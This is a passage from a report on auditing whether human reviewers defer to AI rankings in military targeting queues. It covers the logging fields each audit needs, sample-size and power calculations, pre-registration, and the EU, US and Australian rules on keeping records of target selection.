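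Every method needs a row for each displayed nomination, with the decision and codes for the nomination, queue and reviewer. The table lists the minimum each method needs beyond that.

| Method | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| Approval rates by rank | Rank at decision time, whether the reviewer reached the nomination, whether it came from an earlier session |
| Random reordering | Display position, order assigned and its probability, later re-sorting or filtering |
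| Hiding the machine's assessment | Hidden score and rank, what the screen showed |
| Tier boundary | Unrounded score, displayed tier, boundary in force, manual edits with the earlier values |
| Near-ties | Unrounded scores of both neighbors, rule for breaking ties |
| Comparing software versions | Version used and how it was chosen, stored inputs for running the other version |
| Separating examination from default approval | Evidence opened and for how long, known merit for some nominations |
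| Re-review by a panel | Evidence as it stood at the time, for rejections as well as approvals |

### What an incomplete log hides

Some organizations may record only the nominations they approved, since those lead to action. Reviewer B from the earlier comparison approved 90 of 100 nominations in the top half and 60 of 100 in the bottom half. Without the rejections, the log would contain only the 150 approvals. A reviewer who saw only those 150 nominations and approved them all would leave the same log.

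An auditor who knows that every queue had eight nominations and that reviewers always finished their queues can calculate the missing totals from the number of queues, so a random reordering could still give a result. The tier comparison would still be impossible without the scores of rejected nominations, and a panel would have no rejected files to reassess.

Overwriting scores causes a different problem, because it makes the jump in approval at a tier boundary look smaller than it was. In the earlier tier example, reviewers approved 91 percent of nominations just above the boundary and 78 percent just below it, a jump of 13 points. Suppose the machine keeps rescoring nominations as new imagery arrives and saves only the latest score. If 20 percent of the nominations now on each side had the other label when the reviewer decided, the approval rate calculated from the log is 0.8 × 91 + 0.2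 × 78 = 88.4 percent above the boundary and 80.6 percent below it, so the measured jump is only 7.8 points.

Overwriting scores can also produce a jump where the label had no effect, as the nudged scores described earlier can. If analysts add sources to nominations after reviewers approve them, the new scores can lift some approved nominations over the boundary, which concentrates approvals just above it. To prevent both problems, the software should add a new timestamped row whenever a score changes and keep the old row unchanged.

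### How many decisions an audit needs

The required number depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect. By convention, a test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of decisions in each arm, meaning each of the two groups compared, is then about

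n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For rates of 90 and 85 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

| Approval rates to tell apart | Decisions per arm |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 89% | About 14,700 |
| 98% and 97% | About 3,800 |

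These figures assume independent decisions. If the organization assigns whole queues to an arm, decisions in the same queue share a reviewer, a day and often a type of target, so they tend to agree. With m decisions per queue and a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For queues of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the 680 decisions to about 1,330, or 67 queues per arm. A correlation of 0.2 would raise them to nearly 3,300. The auditor can estimate the correlation from existing logs before the experiment starts.

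Many designs use only part of each queue. If an experiment swaps the nominations in positions 2 and 7 and the auditor follows the one that the machine ranked second, each queue contributes one decision. The auditor then needs 680 queues per arm, or about nine months of work for a team that handles five queues a day. A full shuffle lets the auditor compare the first and last positions within the same queue. Correlation between decisions in the same queue then helps slightly, because a lenient reviewer is more likely to approve nominations in both positions. With a correlation of 0.05, about 650 queues in total are enough.

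Comparisons at a tier boundary need more data because the fitted lines roughly double the standard error, and offsetting that takes four times as many nominations. Detecting a jump from 85 to 90 percent therefore requires about 2,700 nominations on each side of the boundary, all within the chosen bandwidth.

### When reviewers approve almost everything

Near-universal approval limits how much rank can change the outcome, and it can hide a strong effect of rank on whether the reviewer reads the file. For example, a reviewer might open 90 percent of files at the top of the queue and 70 percent at the bottom, approve 96 percent of the nominations whose files they open, and approve all the others by default.

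| Outcome | Top | Bottom | Decisions per arm to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| File opened | 90% | 70% | About 60 |
| Nomination approved | 96.4% | 97.2% | About 7,600 |

If the unopened nominations are as good as the opened ones, the 0.8-point difference means that reading the file would have prevented eight extra approvals per 1,000. An audit of a few hundred approvals would almost certainly miss this difference but would easily detect the drop in examination.

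Examination is therefore the better outcome to measure when reviewers approve nearly every nomination and the auditor suspects that they stop reading. It can't detect a reviewer who studies every file but then decides by rank, or who approves to avoid justifying passing over a "high priority" nomination. To detect those reviewers, the auditor has to measure approval, preferably among borderline nominations, where reviewers are more divided.

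Reading time is more informative than a record of which files were opened, but a few extreme values can distort its average. If times vary with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, about 250 decisions per arm are enough to detect a difference of 10 seconds. In an arm of that size, one file left open over an hour's lunch adds 14 seconds to the average. The auditor can avoid this by comparing medians, or the share of files open for at least some minimum time, and should choose the measure before seeing the data.

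### Single reviewers and many tests

An organization that finds an average rank effect will want to know which reviewers are responsible, but a single reviewer seldom makes enough decisions for a reliable estimate. With 100 decisions per arm and approval rates of about 90 and 85 percent, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, so a reviewer who ignores rank could show a 9-point effect by chance.

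Testing many reviewers makes false alarms likely. If 40 reviewers all ignore rank and the auditor tests each at the 5 percent level, two will fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is 87 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so the auditor would test each reviewer at the 0.125 percent level. Detecting a drop from 90 to 85 percent then takes about 1,440 decisions per arm from every reviewer. Testing many pairs of positions causes the same problem.

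Partial pooling gives a more sensible estimate of one reviewer's effect by combining that reviewer's data with the group average. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, true effects vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 3, and one reviewer's estimated effect is 17 points with a standard error of 4.7. The reviewer's own data get a weight of 3²/(3² + 4.7²), or 29 percent. The pooled estimate is 5 + 0.29 × 12 = 8.5 points, about half the raw figure. That might justify talking to the reviewer or looking at more files, but it would be a poor basis for discipline.

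### Reporting a null result

A finding of "no significant effect" can come from a careful audit or from one too small to detect an effect. Suppose that in two audits of different sizes, reviewers approve 90 percent of nominations near the top of the machine's ranking and 89 percent of comparable nominations near the bottom.

| Decisions per arm | Estimated drop | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
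| 100 | 1 point | −7.5 to 9.5 points |
| 700 | 1 point | −2.2 to 4.2 points |

Neither result is statistically significant. The larger audit makes a drop of more than about 4 percentage points implausible, while the smaller one can't rule out a drop of 9. A report should give these limits and explain what they mean in practice. If reviewers decide on 500 nominations a day, a 4-point drop could still change 20 of those decisions.

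Before the audit, the organization can also set the largest effect it would tolerate, say 3 points in either direction, and claim that the effect is small only if the whole interval falls within that range. If the true effect is zero and approval is about 90 percent, an 80 percent chance of being able to make that claim requires about 2,100 decisions per arm. Showing that rank hardly matters can take three times as much data as finding a 5-point effect.

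### Running the audit

Pre-registration means writing down the main comparison, the outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding cases before anyone sees the results. It prevents an auditor from trying several outcomes and reporting the most striking, and an organization from dropping a month with unfavorable results. The plan should also say when data collection stops. An auditor who tests the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one test is significant, has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent. If an armed force can't publish a plan because it describes classified software, it can deposit the plan with an inspector general or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets anyone confirm later that the plan hasn't changed.

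Telling reviewers about an experiment may change how they work, but hiding it could damage their trust in the software and in their superiors. A reasonable compromise is to tell all reviewers, well in advance, that the software records what they open and sometimes varies the display, without saying which queues are affected. The organization can compare opening rates before and after the announcement to see whether it changed behavior. A study of old logs avoids this problem because reviewers made those decisions before anyone planned the audit.

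An analyst can do most of the statistical work without the target files. They can estimate a rank effect from scores, positions, times and decisions, with codes in place of names, places and images. Only the panel that reassesses merit needs the files. The coded data may still be sensitive, because the timing of approvals can reveal the pace of an operation, so the analyst will usually need a clearance. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should hold the key that links codes to reviewers.

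Some outside auditors already have part of the necessary authority. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) names several, including the Australian National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the defence intelligence agencies.

Once reviewers learn that the organization measures examination time, some will leave files open while they do something else. A minimum of 20 seconds would probably produce a cluster of times just above 20. The auditor can look for that cluster and check whether the reviewer scrolled or opened the images. Seeded nominations offer a stronger check. If reviewers who keep invalid files open longer are no more likely to reject them, the recorded time doesn't measure examination. Rejection rates are just as easy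 to manipulate, because a reviewer under pressure to look independent can reject a few low-ranked nominations without reading them. Keeping audit data out of performance reviews would reduce the incentive to manipulate either measure.

### What current rules require

No public rule in the European Union, the United States or Australia appears to require an armed force to keep a record of the order in which a reviewer saw nominations.

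The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging duties, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For civilian systems that the act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic event logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies and users to keep them for at least six months. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and override the output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, Article 12 lists minimum fields to log, including the input data behind a match and who verified it, but not the order in which those people saw the candidates.

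In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The semi-autonomous category includes weapon systems that cue possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to engage. A ranked list built into a missile battery would probably qualify, but a separate decision-support program that sends approved targets to other units might not. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Army lawyer DiNapoli finds a regulatory gap for AI in target development. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

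Where the directive applies, it requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. It also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for standards on collecting data after a system enters service. An organization could meet the audit requirement by documenting how the machine calculates its scores, without keeping a record of what the reviewer saw.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text appears to be public. The memorandum contains no duty to log reviewers' decisions. It orders a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, so stricter rules could exist that are not public. It also calls for contracts or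 other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should help an auditor establish when a model changed.

Congress has considered going further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require records of target selection data and logic (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), though its passage was uncertain that summer. A Senate bill on GovInfo adds "human operator actions" to the records, in enough detail for a review after an engagement. That would be an improvement, but a force could comply by keeping records only of the targets it engaged, which would leave an auditor without records of the rejections. The House draft deals more directly with decision-support software. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for systems that influence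 decisions about force, including target development (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

Australia's policy of March 2026 applies to all AI in its armed forces, so it covers a targeting queue whether or not the queue counts as a weapon. The Department of Defence requires a traceable relationship between a system's inputs and outputs, and an identifiable official accountable for each outcome. Officials must document delegations, transfers of accountability, and a system's risks and controls. The policy doesn't specify log fields. The country's general government policy on AI can't supply them because, according to Australian Government Architecture, it doesn't apply to the defence portfolio.

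An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, argues that the March policy sets principles without giving commanders an operational standard. It proposes a review record for each AI-derived strike, listing the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any warning about the training data. Each unit would set its own retention rule. Like the Senate bill, this would document strikes but not rejected nominations. The article also proposes that the operator read out the confidence score and the commander acknowledge it before authorizing a strike. This would show that the commander had heard the score, but it might give the score more influence. A unit could test for this by skipping the step in half of its exercises.

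Written requirements don't guarantee records. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some still at an early stage. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the testing office that sets data collection standards under Directive 3000.09.
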